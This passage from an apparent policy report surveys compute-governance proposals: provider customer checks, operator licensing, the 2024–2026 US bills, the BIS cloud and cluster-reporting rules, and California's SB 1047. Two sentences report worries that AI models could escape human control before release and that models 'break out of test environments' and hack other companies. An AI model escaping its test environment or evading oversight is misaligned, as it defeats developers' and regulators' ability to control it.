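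Classification could also become harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that training and inference may come to look more alike in outside measurements. It adds that the distinction may matter less for regulation, because developers can increasingly make models more capable by using more compute at inference.

Heim and colleagues suggest combining a classifier with customer declarations. The customer first declares what it will do with the compute. The provider then uses the classifier to test that declaration and follows up if the two don't match or the result is uncertain. An error rate of 3 percent is much easier to accept if a false alarm leads to a question rather than an immediate shutdown.

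### Pooling reports from several providers

Each provider sees only the compute it supplies. If a customer rents half its chips from one company and half from another, neither company will know the total, even if both keep accurate records. Egan and Heim therefore want providers to share information. Because competitors that do this may risk breaking antitrust law, Egan and Heim ask the US government to publish guidance. They also point to cryptographic methods that let two companies identify shared customers without revealing the rest.

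*Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) also concludes that providers would struggle to detect a divided run without sharing information. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) gives the most detailed plan for sharing it. Providers would verify each customer's identity, replace the name with a code and report large jobs to a central regulator. The regulator would add up jobs that a customer ran one after another. It would also add up simultaneous jobs that exchanged a lot of data, since they might be parts of the same training run. If the combined size or speed exceeded a threshold, the regulator would inspect the customer.

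Providers would have to report jobs well below the legal threshold to catch a training run split into smaller jobs. For a legal threshold of 10^26 FLOP, Seferis and Fist suggest flagging individual jobs of 10^24 FLOP or more. At 40 percent efficiency, a customer with 1,000 H100s would reach that level in about 29 days, so the system would cover many more companies than the few that Egan and Heim had in mind.

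Seferis and Fist assume that fewer than ten providers can host frontier training and that these providers will cooperate. They acknowledge that their method would fail if developers learned to train parts of a frontier model with almost no communication between them. The method also depends on the identity checks, because an owner with two undetected shell companies would receive two codes. They don't test the method on real providers' records.

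### What an operator license would add

Egan and Heim's scheme doesn't need an operator license, because the government could enforce the checks with penalties. But they admit that a regulator might not notice when a provider failed to carry out the checks, since the provider would know far more than the regulator about its own systems. A licensing requirement would let the government make a provider show that its checks worked before renting out any above-threshold compute.

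Heim and colleagues say that licensing "may" have a role, and compare it to the licenses held by operators of other critical infrastructure. Their other proposals could work without licensing. They say supervision is especially needed when the provider and the developer are the same company or close partners, because both gain from rapid progress and have a reason to hide violations. A company like Meta would in effect be checking itself. Heim and colleagues suggest that such companies might have to follow rules on independence and reporting to keep an operating license or to buy the newest chips.

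A license could also require an operator to accept outside measuring equipment. Gargiulo and Kulp write that deploying their probe would require its own regulation. An operator has little reason to let inspectors attach meters to its power cables unless its license to run the cluster requires it.

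## Plans and bills that reach the operators of large clusters

Egan and Heim's customer checks could work without any license. At the other extreme, advocacy groups have written plans that would require a license just to run a large cluster. In Congress, most sponsors of licensing proposals have sought to license the companies that develop or release models, and have asked less of the companies that supply the compute.

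### Licensing the cluster itself

ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans), published *A Narrow Path* in October 2024. The plan's first goal is to keep anyone from building superintelligence for 20 years. It would require operators of clusters above a set speed to hold a compute license, separate from the license a developer would need to train a model. License holders would have to refuse training runs that lacked approval.

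ControlAI's plan fills a gap in Microsoft's blueprint, which didn't specify what an operator should do when a customer had no license. Under the plan, an operator can ask to see the developer's license, and has a strong reason to do so because it holds a license of its own. But because the plan uses a speed threshold, it also covers clusters that never train a frontier model.

The Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group, drafted *Model Legislation* (2024) for congressional offices to borrow from. The bill combined permits for advanced AI with hardware monitoring, changes to civil liability and emergency powers, all under a dedicated government office. The monitoring would give that office its own information on where the chips were. When the group released a new version in April 2025, it led its announcement with testing requirements for advanced AI systems.

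In 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned of extinction from superintelligence, proposed a draft international agreement under which governments would register and monitor clusters. National licenses apply only within a country's borders, so a developer refused in one country could look for a cluster in another. An agreement could prevent this, but only if the countries with large clusters joined.

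Both ControlAI and the institute worry that a model could escape human control before its developer releases it. A license to deploy would come too late to prevent that, so they want controls on training. Legislators who worry more about what people might do with a finished model have less need to involve cluster operators.

### The Senate frameworks of 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley's 2023 framework put its license on developers, and the operator license that Smith called for at their hearing was Microsoft's addition.

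In April 2024, the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed and the independent Angus King proposed a framework that would require companies to get a license before deploying a frontier model. Companies that sold or rented large amounts of compute for AI would not need a license, but they would have to vet their customers and report large purchases or uses.

That December, the group's ideas reached the U.S. Congress as the *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024*. The bill would require owners of large data centers to register their sites, and chip sellers and cloud providers to check foreign customers. A new Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office in the Commerce Department would run both schemes.

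### Registering data centers above 10^20 operations per second

The owner of a "covered data center" would have to report its location and ownership, but not who its customers were or what they were running.

The bill defines a covered data center as a set of machines in one place with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The definition therefore concerns the computers more than the building. At the Helios campus, it would seem to make CoreWeave register, because CoreWeave owns the chips, and not Galaxy, which owns the site. (The reporting section muddies this by referring to "facilities".)

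The threshold also does not specify the precision of the numbers in each operation. An H100 is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so reaching 10^20 operations per second takes 50,000 H100s at 8-bit precision and 100,000 at 16-bit. The five largest sites of late 2026 exceed the threshold at either precision.

A smaller site could still train a model that the bill was meant to cover. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The earlier example of 20,000 chips, at 10^15 FLOP per second each and 40 percent efficiency, would reach that total in:

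10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 12,500,000 seconds

That is about 145 days. The cluster has only a fifth of the capacity at which its owner would have to register, or two-fifths if an inspector counts 8-bit operations. A developer willing to wait that long could therefore train a covered model at a site the government didn't know about, although the developer would still have duties of its own.

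### Checks on foreign customers only

The second duty would apply to sellers of export-controlled chips and to IaaS providers. When dealing with foreign customers, they would follow standards that the new office had to issue within a year. At a minimum, they would have to collect each customer's name, internet address and beneficial owners, and the location where the customer would use the product. They would also have to keep this information and report customers or transactions that might threaten national security.

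This is nearly the opposite of Egan and Heim's design, which selects customers by size rather than nationality. The bill has no minimum purchase, so unless the office added one, the standards would cover a foreign student renting a single server but not an American start-up renting 100,000 chips.

The definition of a foreign customer leaves a second loophole. Any company organized under US law counts as American, as does any person in the United States. A foreign company could therefore rent compute through a Delaware subsidiary, and the bill would not require the provider to ask who owned the subsidiary. Egan and Heim's ownership checks would cover this arrangement.

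The bill also does not require providers to refuse customers. A provider that found a suspicious customer would report it, but the bill sets no procedure for what happens next. A company that trains only its own models would just register the site as its owner, and its other duties would come from being a developer.

### A veto on release

The strongest power in the bill applies to deployment. A developer would test its model for chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and cyber risks, using an evaluation the office designed, and then notify the office before release. The office could open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit deployment if the developer hadn't done enough to reduce the risks.

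The bill's review is weaker than the license in the April framework, which would make a developer wait for permission. The office may choose not to review a model at all, and the bill doesn't expressly stop a developer from releasing a model during a review. The commerce secretary could set timelines by regulation, which might prevent such releases. Training would need no approval, so a cloud provider couldn't screen training runs by asking customers for proof of approval.

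The sponsors' findings help explain the choice. They describe terrorists, hostile states and other "bad actors" using advanced models to build weapons, and most of these actors can't use a model until its developer releases it. The bill also states that new requirements should not keep new companies out of the market. Registration fits that aim because the threshold exempts small data centers. The customer checks fit it less well because they also apply to small cloud providers.

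Knowingly deploying a prohibited model could have brought up to ten years in prison. For other violations, the office could have fined anyone, including data-center owners and cloud providers, up to $1 million a day. An owner that failed to register for a year would have risked $365 million in fines, about 1 percent of the capital cost of the Abilene site but perhaps a fifth of the cost of a cluster just above the threshold (counting 8-bit operations and using the costs per chip given earlier).

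Congress never passed it. The sponsors introduced the bill on December 19, 2024, about two weeks before the congressional session ended, and it lapsed.

### The FRONTIER Act's duties for developers

The next major federal proposal gave operators a smaller role. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported. On July 23, they and four colleagues introduced the draft's section on frontier models as the *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

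The act defines a frontier developer as an entity that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. Its 22 definitions include none for a data center, a cluster or a cloud provider. Heavier duties depend on money:

| Tier | Revenue over three years | Spending on AI development over three years | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large frontier developer | More than $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and hire an independent auditor each year |
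| Very large frontier developer | More than $5 billion | At least $10 billion | The same, plus an assessment by a licensed verification organization |

A company can spend far more than $10 billion on AI chips and stay outside both tiers if it only rents them out. At Abilene, for example, the duties would fall on OpenAI, not Oracle. At Colossus 2, SpaceXAI would have duties for its own models but not for models Anthropic trains there.

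Operators would still take on some of the work through their contracts with developers. A large developer's plan must explain how it protects unreleased model weights from theft or tampering, and a developer that rents its compute would have to get the necessary guards, locks and network security from its cloud provider. The FRONTIER Act would leave the developer to negotiate those security standards with its provider and answer to the government for the result, whereas Microsoft's blueprint would have had the government set them for the data center directly.

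The act licenses the verification organizations. To obtain a license, an organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan for assessing developers. The government would have to revoke the license if, for example, the plan turned out to be misleading. An operator license would use much the same tools, but it would apply them to the company that supplies the developer's chips instead of the people who inspect the developer.

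Regulators could raise the 10^26 threshold but not lower it, although Egan and Heim expected that such a threshold might have to fall. The sponsors seem more worried about covering too many companies. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Obernolte said the act "focuses oversight on the largest developers and most advanced models". His cosponsor Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said that not every AI developer should face the same rules. Neither explained why the act leaves out operators. One likely reason is that a cloud provider that can't see inside its customers' models could supply few of the tests, risk plans and incident reports the act calls for.

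The government could also restrict a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The developer could contest such an order at a hearing, and penalties could reach $10 million per violation per day, according to a summary of the July text from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan (2026). The summary also states that no federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. That could make it harder for the government to use another law to have a cloud provider cut off a dangerous training run.

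The July bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed it as still pending there. Trahan later put forward a revised version without Obernolte as a formal sponsor.

### The three bills of December 2026

By early December, the revised FRONTIER Act had two competitors. Representatives Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican, released a draft of the SAFE AI Act on December 2. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act the next day, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three proposals and finds a similar structure: a new regulator in the Commerce Department, a system of tests for advanced models, and a government power to block dangerous ones.

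| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent verification organizations | Independent verification organizations | Government evaluators inside AI companies |
| Approval before release | No general requirement | Required | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |
| Limits on the pace of development | No | No | Yes, if the regulator requires them |
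| Status on December 4, 2026 | Revised text released | Introduced in the Senate | Discussion draft |

All the duties that Hashim and colleagues describe fall on developers or on those who test their models. The comparison is short, so it could easily omit a minor provision on cloud providers, but it would probably mention a license for cluster operators.

The MONITOR Act comes closest to the older licensing proposals because it would require developers to get approval before releasing a model. An operator could ask to see that approval before hosting a finished model for the public, but not before a training run. The same is true of the license that Smith described to Senator Ossoff.

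The SAFE AI Act would apply earlier in development, with evaluators testing models before a company used them internally as well as before release. It responds to a different fear from the one behind the 2024 Senate bill. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), published by her office, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs said that companies write their own rules while their models "break out of test environments" and hack other companies. A veto on public release would not prevent harm from a model still inside the laboratory. Maloy gave a simpler reason for targeting developers, saying they ought to show that they have "done their homework" before their systems go into wide use.

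Schiff's published reasons also concern developers. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Schiff (2026) called independent monitors inside AI companies one of the most promising ideas and wanted a law requiring every company to accept them. A monitor in the developer's office can look at the model and question the people training it. Heim and colleagues turned to cloud providers partly because nobody outside the developer had that kind of access. If Congress grants it, the government will have less reason to use operators to watch developers, but just as much reason to use them to cut off a developer that defies an order.

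The SAFE AI Act has one provision that could still affect cluster operators. It would let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation require companies to set and follow limits on how fast their models improve, or on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the easiest of those inputs to count. If the center capped a developer's training compute, the developer would presumably report its own use, and the cloud provider's bills would be the obvious way to check that report. Unless providers had a duty to hand over the bills, the center would have to get them from the developer or through its evaluators.

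Most of the act would take effect after 18 months, but the commerce secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. Beyer said the sponsors were still seeking comments from experts, so a reporting duty for cloud providers could be added.

Congress has pursued duties on compute suppliers mainly through export controls. The week the two new bills appeared, members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of the company's chips to China. The Remote Access Security Act, a separate bill, would extend export controls to chips that foreign customers rent over the internet. A supplier's duties under such laws depend on who the customer is and where it is based, so an American developer training a dangerous model on American chips would not trigger them.

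## The US rules on cloud customer identification and cluster reporting, 2021 to 2025

Congress had passed none of these bills by early December 2026, but the executive branch had tried to impose some of the same duties by regulation. Two presidential orders directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to identify foreign customers and report those customers' large training runs, and to require owners of very large clusters to report the clusters. Commerce proposed two rules in 2024 to carry out the orders, but it had finalized neither when President Trump revoked the more recent order in January 2025.

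### Order 13984: hackers who rent American servers

Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which had nothing to do with AI, on January 19, 2021, the last full day of his first term. According to Insurance Journal's *Trump Order Allows Government to Block Use of U.S. Cloud Services* (2021), observers saw it as a response to a hacking campaign that had used infected SolarWinds software to target government agencies, among others.

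Foreign hackers could rent an American server, attack from it and move to another before investigators obtained any records. Foreign resellers of American cloud capacity made this easier because they might not check who their customers were. *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (Trump, 2021) gave Commerce 180 days to propose rules requiring US IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign account holders and keep records about them. Commerce would also be able to restrict the accounts of foreign hackers, or of customers in countries where many hackers used American clouds.

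Hackers may need only one server, so the order set no minimum size for an account. Commerce asked for preliminary comments in September 2021 and received 21. It published a proposed rule in January 2024, about two and a half years late. By then, a new order had added requirements on AI.

### Order 14110: training runs and clusters

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order on AI safety, on October 30, 2023. It created three reporting duties that bear on compute:

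- Companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, would report their training plans, their security measures and the results of safety tests.
- Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster would report its existence, location and total computing power.
- US cloud providers would report foreign customers who used their services to train large models that could help with cyberattacks.

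Cloud providers' duties concerning foreign customers rested on the president's emergency economic powers, while the reporting duties of American developers and cluster owners rested on the Defense Production Act. Commerce therefore wrote a separate rule for each set of duties.

### Who would count as a cloud provider

The cloud rule is *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), issued by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that administers export controls.

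Under the proposal, any US person offering an IaaS product would count as a provider. The definition covers rented servers of every kind, including free trials, and services such as content delivery networks, which have little to do with training AI. BIS considered exempting small companies but decided against it, because attackers could use a small provider to reach the wider network.

US resellers would have the same duties as other providers. BIS could not regulate foreign resellers as easily, so it proposed that US providers sell only to foreign resellers that ran an equivalent identification program. If a reseller failed to fix a problem, the provider would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

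Foreign subsidiaries of American cloud companies would not count as US providers, which leaves a possible gap. A customer could, for example, rent from an American company's subsidiary in Singapore. The subsidiary would probably count as a foreign reseller if it resold its parent's capacity, but not if it owned and ran its own chips.

The company doing the training would have to report it, not the owner of the building where it takes place. In one of BIS's examples, an American company has to file the report when it trains a model for a foreign customer on computers that it keeps in someone else's facility.

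### Collecting and verifying identities

Each provider would write a "Customer Identification Program". Before opening an account for a foreign customer, it would collect the customer's name, address, email address, telephone number and means of payment, and ask where the customer planned to use the service. It would also log the internet addresses used to manage the account. Trump's order had listed national identification numbers too, but BIS dropped them because it considered them too burdensome to verify.

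The provider would also have to identify beneficial owners, whom BIS defines much as Egan and Heim do. The provider could verify identities with documents or by other means, as long as it formed a reasonable belief about who the customer was. The program would have to specify when the provider would refuse or close an account because verification had failed. Providers would keep the records for two years after a customer closed or last used an account.

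American customers would be exempt only after the provider had established that they and all their beneficial owners were American. A foreign-owned subsidiary in Delaware would therefore normally go through the check, which it could have avoided under the Senate bill of December 2024. The provider would have to question every customer to find out which ones were foreign. BIS's explanation of the rule says that providers would collect the basic data from all customers, but the draft regulation requires it only from foreign ones.

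Providers would certify their programs to BIS every year. They would state how many customers they had, name their foreign resellers, list foreign accounts whose owners they had failed to verify, and describe their tools for detecting reportable training runs. Heim and colleagues had to interview providers to learn what the providers could detect, and the certifications would have given the government this information directly.

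A new provider would have to submit its certification before opening an account for any foreign customer. This requirement is the closest the cloud rule comes to a license, but the provider would not have to wait for approval. BIS could request audits and demand corrections afterwards. It could also exempt providers from the identification program if they had strong enough measures against abuse, though they would still have to report training runs.

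### Reports on foreign training runs

A provider would have 15 days to report a transaction with a foreign person that resulted, or could result, in the training of a large AI model with capabilities useful for cyberattacks. These capabilities include finding software vulnerabilities and generating disinformation. The proposal set no FLOP threshold for these models. BIS planned to publish the technical conditions separately and update them as the technology changed.

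Providers could not avoid the duty by ignoring evidence, because "knowledge" of a transaction includes having reason to believe it has occurred. In BIS's example, an American company invests in a foreign one and pays partly in cloud credits. The American company must file a report if it has reason to believe the foreign company will use the credits to train such a model. A run can also become reportable after it has started, if new information suggests that the model will meet the technical conditions.

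The report would identify the customer, estimate the number of operations in the run, and give the expected start and end dates and the type of chip. A provider could work most of this out from the contract and its own hardware. It would have more trouble answering the questions about the security of the trained weights and any unauthorized access to model weights in the previous four years. The draft doesn't specify whose weights these are. If they are the customer's, the provider would have to ask the customer. BIS estimated that a report would take 20 minutes on average, which seems too low.

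The 15-day deadline suits large contracts, since customers usually sign them well before training begins and the draft counts proposed deals as transactions. It works less well when an existing customer changes its plans, because the largest clusters could finish a training run long before the report was due.

Reporting would not stop the run either. BIS could ask for more information, but the provider would have another 15 days to reply, and the customer could keep training in the meantime.

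### The power to restrict customers

The cloud rule's power to cut off customers came from the 2021 order and concerned hacking. The commerce secretary could prohibit or set conditions on accounts for a foreign person who had repeatedly used American cloud services for attacks or supplied those services to attackers. The secretary could do the same for customers in a country with a significant number of such people. Before acting, the secretary would consult other departments and consider the damage to US providers and legitimate business. A restriction would expire after a year unless the secretary extended it.

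A foreign company that trained a very large model but did no hacking would fall outside this power. BIS could have responded less directly by assessing a provider's compliance and then recommending measures against the risk of someone training a foreign-owned model on its service. It could also have reviewed the transaction under a separate program that lets it prohibit certain technology deals. The proposal doesn't specify when BIS would use that program against a training run, so a provider would have no clear instruction to refuse one.

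### Penalties and Commerce's cost estimate

The maximum civil penalty per violation would be the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For a $50 million contract, the maximum would be $100 million. A willful violation could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison.

BIS estimated the annualized cost of compliance at $270,672 to $171.7 million. Much of this range comes from uncertainty about how many firms the rule would cover. The low estimate assumes 25 providers, many of which already collect the required data. The high estimate adds all 1,812 telecommunications resellers in the United States, although BIS thought that most of them didn't resell cloud services. The average cost per firm is about $11,000 in the low estimate and $93,000 in the high estimate.

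These figures cover managers' and lawyers' time. They leave out any business American providers might lose to foreign clouds, a loss some commenters had warned about. BIS also lacked the data to put a value on the benefits.

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, agreed with the goal but argued in its *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024) that the proposed measures would be ineffective. Feldgoise and Dohmen, in *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, supported the identity checks but wanted BIS to postpone the AI provisions until allied countries adopted matching rules. Without such rules, a foreign developer could avoid being reported by renting from a provider in one of those countries.

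### The reporting rule of September 2024

BIS published its proposed reporting rule in the Federal Register (2024) on September 11, 2024. The rule would apply to US persons planning to train a model with more than 10^26 operations, or to acquire a cluster above a certain speed, within the next six months.

These companies would notify BIS by email every quarter. BIS would then send them questions to answer within 30 days. The topics listed in the proposal include training plans, the ownership and protection of model weights, and the results of tests for dangerous capabilities. All the listed topics concern models, even though Biden's order also called for reports on each cluster's location and computing power. The list wasn't exhaustive, so BIS could still have asked about clusters. Once a company had nothing more to report, it would confirm this for seven quarters in a row.

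A cloud provider would therefore report its own large clusters but not what American customers did with them. At the Abilene site, Oracle would report the hardware and OpenAI would report its training. BIS would have no figure on the training from Oracle to compare with OpenAI's.

BIS expected the rule to apply to at most 15 companies and to take them a combined 5,000 hours a year. It had already collected similar information through a mandatory survey, sent on January 26, 2024 to companies it had identified as developing or planning dual-use models. That survey appears to be the only part of the scheme that companies were ever required to comply with.

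| | Cloud rule, January 2024 | Reporting rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Who reports | US cloud providers | US developers and owners of large clusters |
| Subject of the report | Foreign customers | The company's own models and clusters |
| Threshold | None for identity checks; BIS would set conditions for training reports | 10^26 operations for a run; 10^20 operations per second for a cluster |
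| Timing | Within 15 days for training runs; yearly for certifications | Quarterly, covering plans for the next six months |
| Power to stop a training run | Indirect at most | None |
| Legal basis | Emergency economic powers | Defense Production Act |

### The cluster threshold

BIS defined a large cluster as a set of machines with a theoretical maximum speed above 10^20 operations per second, connected at more than 300 gigabits per second. The Senate bill of December 2024 used the same speed threshold but counted only machines in one place.

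BIS also specified that a multiplication followed by an addition counts as two operations. The speed must exclude "sparsity", a shortcut in which a chip skips some of the zeros in a calculation, because it can double the advertised speed. But like the Senate bill, the rule doesn't specify the precision of the numbers, so the threshold is again roughly 100,000 H100s at 16-bit precision or half as many at 8-bit.

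The thresholds for clusters and training runs fit together. At 40 percent of its maximum speed, a cluster right at the threshold would perform 10^26 operations in:

10^26 ÷ (10^20 × 0.4) = 2,500,000 seconds

That is about 29 days, or 39 days at 30 percent efficiency and 23 days at 50 percent. The cluster threshold therefore covers machines that can train a reportable model in about a month. As under the Senate bill, the owner of a smaller cluster would not have to report it, even though it could train the same model more slowly. The developer would still have to report the run.

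At the per-chip prices given earlier, 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion to $4.5 billion, so nobody would cross the threshold by accident. An owner could try to stay below it by using a slower connection between two halves of a cluster, but this would leave expensive chips idle whenever a job used both halves.

Under the quarterly schedule, some runs could finish before companies had to report them. A notice due on April 15 would cover plans up to October 15. If a company decided on April 16 to start a new run, a cluster at the threshold could finish it by mid-May, two months before the next notice was due on July 15. Most developers plan large runs further ahead, but the problem grows as clusters get faster. In November 2026, Colossus 2 had nearly 15 times the threshold capacity, so the whole cluster could perform 10^26 operations in about two days.

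### The legal authorities and their limits

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act lets a president regulate transactions involving foreign interests after declaring an emergency over a threat from abroad. The cloud rule relies on an emergency declared in April 2015 over cyberattacks. In the White House's *Letters to the Speaker of the House and President of the Senate* (2023), Biden reported Order 14110 to Congress as a further step in the same emergency.

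This legal basis probably explains two odd features of the cloud rule. The rule covers only foreign customers, because the act gives presidents no general power over business between Americans. It also defines the models of concern by their usefulness in cyberattacks, because cyberattacks are the declared emergency. An opponent could argue that a training run by a foreign company with no history of hacking has too little to do with that emergency. The government would answer that such a model could automate attacks, and that officials need to know who is training one before the attacks begin.

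The Defense Production Act is a 1950 law that helps the government secure supplies for national defense. BIS relied on the Act's authority to collect information for studies of the industrial base. BIS argued that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software increasingly use AI, so the government needs to know which companies can supply advanced models and whether those models are reliable.

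The argument is strongest for reports on clusters, which are a form of industrial capacity, and weaker for reports on tests of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. BIS said it needed those test results to prepare the defense industry for adversaries who might use such models, but a critic could reasonably call this safety regulation. A critic could also question whether a power to conduct industry studies supports permanent quarterly reports, though the act allows the president to require reports by regulation.

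Neither rule was finalized, so courts have not settled these questions. Neither law seems a promising basis for a general operator license. The Defense Production Act power that BIS used is for gathering information, and the emergency powers would not easily reach an American company training its own model on its own chips. A president who wanted to make operators get permission before opening a cluster would probably need a new law from Congress.

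### After the revocation of Order 14110

Both proposals were still on BIS's regulatory agenda in December 2024, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Regulatory Agenda Previews New Emerging Tech Controls, AI Chip Rule* (2024). Trump revoked Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office.

The revocation ended the instructions for Commerce to require reports on advanced models, large clusters and foreign training runs, along with the explicit instruction to make foreign resellers check their customers' identities. The reporting rule lost its purpose before it took effect. AGORA's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), an entry in a database of AI laws and policies, describes it as a proposal that BIS had not finalized.

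BIS may still be able to collect the same information by sending AI companies another survey, as long as Congress keeps the relevant part of the Defense Production Act in force. Its authority to survey industry came from an older order that delegates powers under the act, and Trump's revocation of the AI order didn't affect that delegation.

Order 13984 remained in force. Days before the change of president, the message to Congress in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Taking Additional Steps With Respect to Significant Malicious Cyber-Enabled Activities* still cited it as part of the continuing cyber emergency. Commerce therefore kept its mandate to require identity checks and its power to restrict foreign customers involved in hacking, and could finalize those parts of the cloud rule without a new order.

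The training reports would be harder to keep, because Order 13984 is about identifying account holders and stopping hackers and doesn't mention AI. Commerce could still point out that the draft regulation lists Order 13984 among its legal authorities and doesn't list Order 14110.

Commerce appears to have neither finalized nor withdrawn the cloud rule by December 2026. FR Tracker matches proposed rules with final ones, and its page *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) showed no match in early 2026, although the page could be incomplete. As a proposal, the rule does not require cloud providers to identify anyone. In November 2026 BIS issued an export control rule instead. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the new rule requires licenses for advanced chips in data centers that provide significant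 compute to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries.

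## California's SB 1047 and the duties of cluster operators

California came closer than the federal government to requiring customer checks by law. In August 2024, while both federal rules were unfinished, the state legislature passed SB 1047, a frontier AI bill by Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

Most of the bill concerned developers, who would have had to write a safety plan before training a very large model and hire an outside auditor every year. One section covered companies that rent out computing power. In the state Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), Wiener said this section was meant to prevent "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI.

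### Which clusters and customers the bill covered

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) defines a computing cluster as a set of machines that can train AI, has a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second, and is connected by a network of more than 100 gigabits per second. The federal reporting rule used the same capacity figure. The definition has no geographical limit. None of the five largest sites of late 2026 is in California, so the state might have had to persuade a court that it could regulate an operator in Texas or Tennessee.

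An operator's duties would begin when a customer used enough compute to train a "covered model". Until 2027, the term would mainly cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations, using compute worth more than $100 million at average cloud prices. A state agency could then change the operations threshold but not the dollar threshold, which would rise only with inflation.

Cluster operators' duties depended on what a customer could have done with the compute, so a company that used rented chips only to answer chatbot queries could trigger them without training anything. A company training on its own chips, like Meta, would have had duties only as a developer.

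SB 1047 would also have covered any model made by fine-tuning (further training) an existing covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million. An operator normally can't see whether a customer is starting from an existing model, so a cautious operator might have applied these lower thresholds to every customer. The bill also set no period for adding up a customer's computing use, so a customer with modest use could have reached the threshold after several years.

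### What the operator would have to do

For these customers, the operator needed written policies and procedures to do six things:

- Collect the customer's identity, business purpose, email address, telephone number and payment details, including any card number or cryptocurrency wallet address.
- Assess whether the customer intends to train a covered model.
- Validate the customer's information and repeat the assessment before each further use, if the customer repeatedly uses that much compute.
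- Keep the internet addresses from which the customer uses or manages the cluster, with the date and time of each access.
- Keep appropriate records of these steps for seven years and give them to the state attorney general on request.
- Be able to promptly shut down any resources the customer is using to train or run its models.

These checks are lighter than the ones Egan and Heim designed. The operator wouldn't have to identify the customer's beneficial owners, and the bill expressly requires it to validate information only for repeat customers. A shell company training a single model would therefore get the lightest check. But the duties cover American customers as well as foreign ones, unlike those in the federal cloud rule.

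The bill gave operators little guidance on what would count as compliance. They would have had to "consider" industry best practices and federal guidance, but not follow them. The bill listed factors for judging whether developers had taken the "reasonable care" it required of them, but it had no such list for operators. An operator that followed sensible procedures and was deceived anyway would probably have complied, but a court would have had to decide how thoroughly operators must check their customers.

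It is also unclear whether the attorney general could have obtained customers' details. According to the unsigned *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, apparently written by supporters, operators would hand over records of their own actions but not customer records. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), which analyzes a June version of the bill, lists the customer information and then refers to operators providing "the above records", which seems to include that information. The bill's final wording, "records of actions taken", fits the summary's reading better. Under that reading, an investigator could confirm that an operator had checked a customer's identity but couldn't learn who the customer was, so the records would be of limited use.

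### A customer who crosses the threshold

Suppose an operator has a cluster of 150,000 chips like those in the earlier examples, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second. A customer rents 20,000 of them from month to month. At an assumed market price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the customer pays $1.2 million a day. The bill's capacity test applies to the whole cluster, so this cluster meets it, although a separate cluster of 20,000 chips would be too small.

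At peak speed, the customer could perform 10^26 operations by day 58. Its spending passes $100 million on day 84, so a cautious operator would treat that as the day on which the customer crosses the threshold. An operator that assumed 40 percent efficiency would wait until day 145. (Under the fine-tuning figures, the cautious date would be day 18.) The operator would then have to take these steps:

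1. It collects the customer's identity, contact details, payment details and business purpose. The bill refers to "prospective" customers, so the safest course is to do this before the rental begins, even though the operator doesn't yet know how long the customer will stay.
2. It assesses whether the customer plans to train a covered model. Suppose the customer says yes. The operator records the answer and can let the job go ahead. It doesn't have to tell the state.
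3. While the customer uses the chips, the operator logs each access and maintains a way to cut off all 20,000 chips quickly.
4. If the customer returns for a second job of this size, the operator validates the information from the first step and asks about training again before the job starts.
5. It keeps its records for seven years in case the attorney general asks for them.

If the customer falsely says in the second step that it will only run a chatbot, the outcome depends on what it means to "assess" an intention. The bill doesn't expressly require the operator to compare the answer with the cluster's power use or network traffic, a check that Heim and colleagues proposed.

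### Penalties and lawsuits

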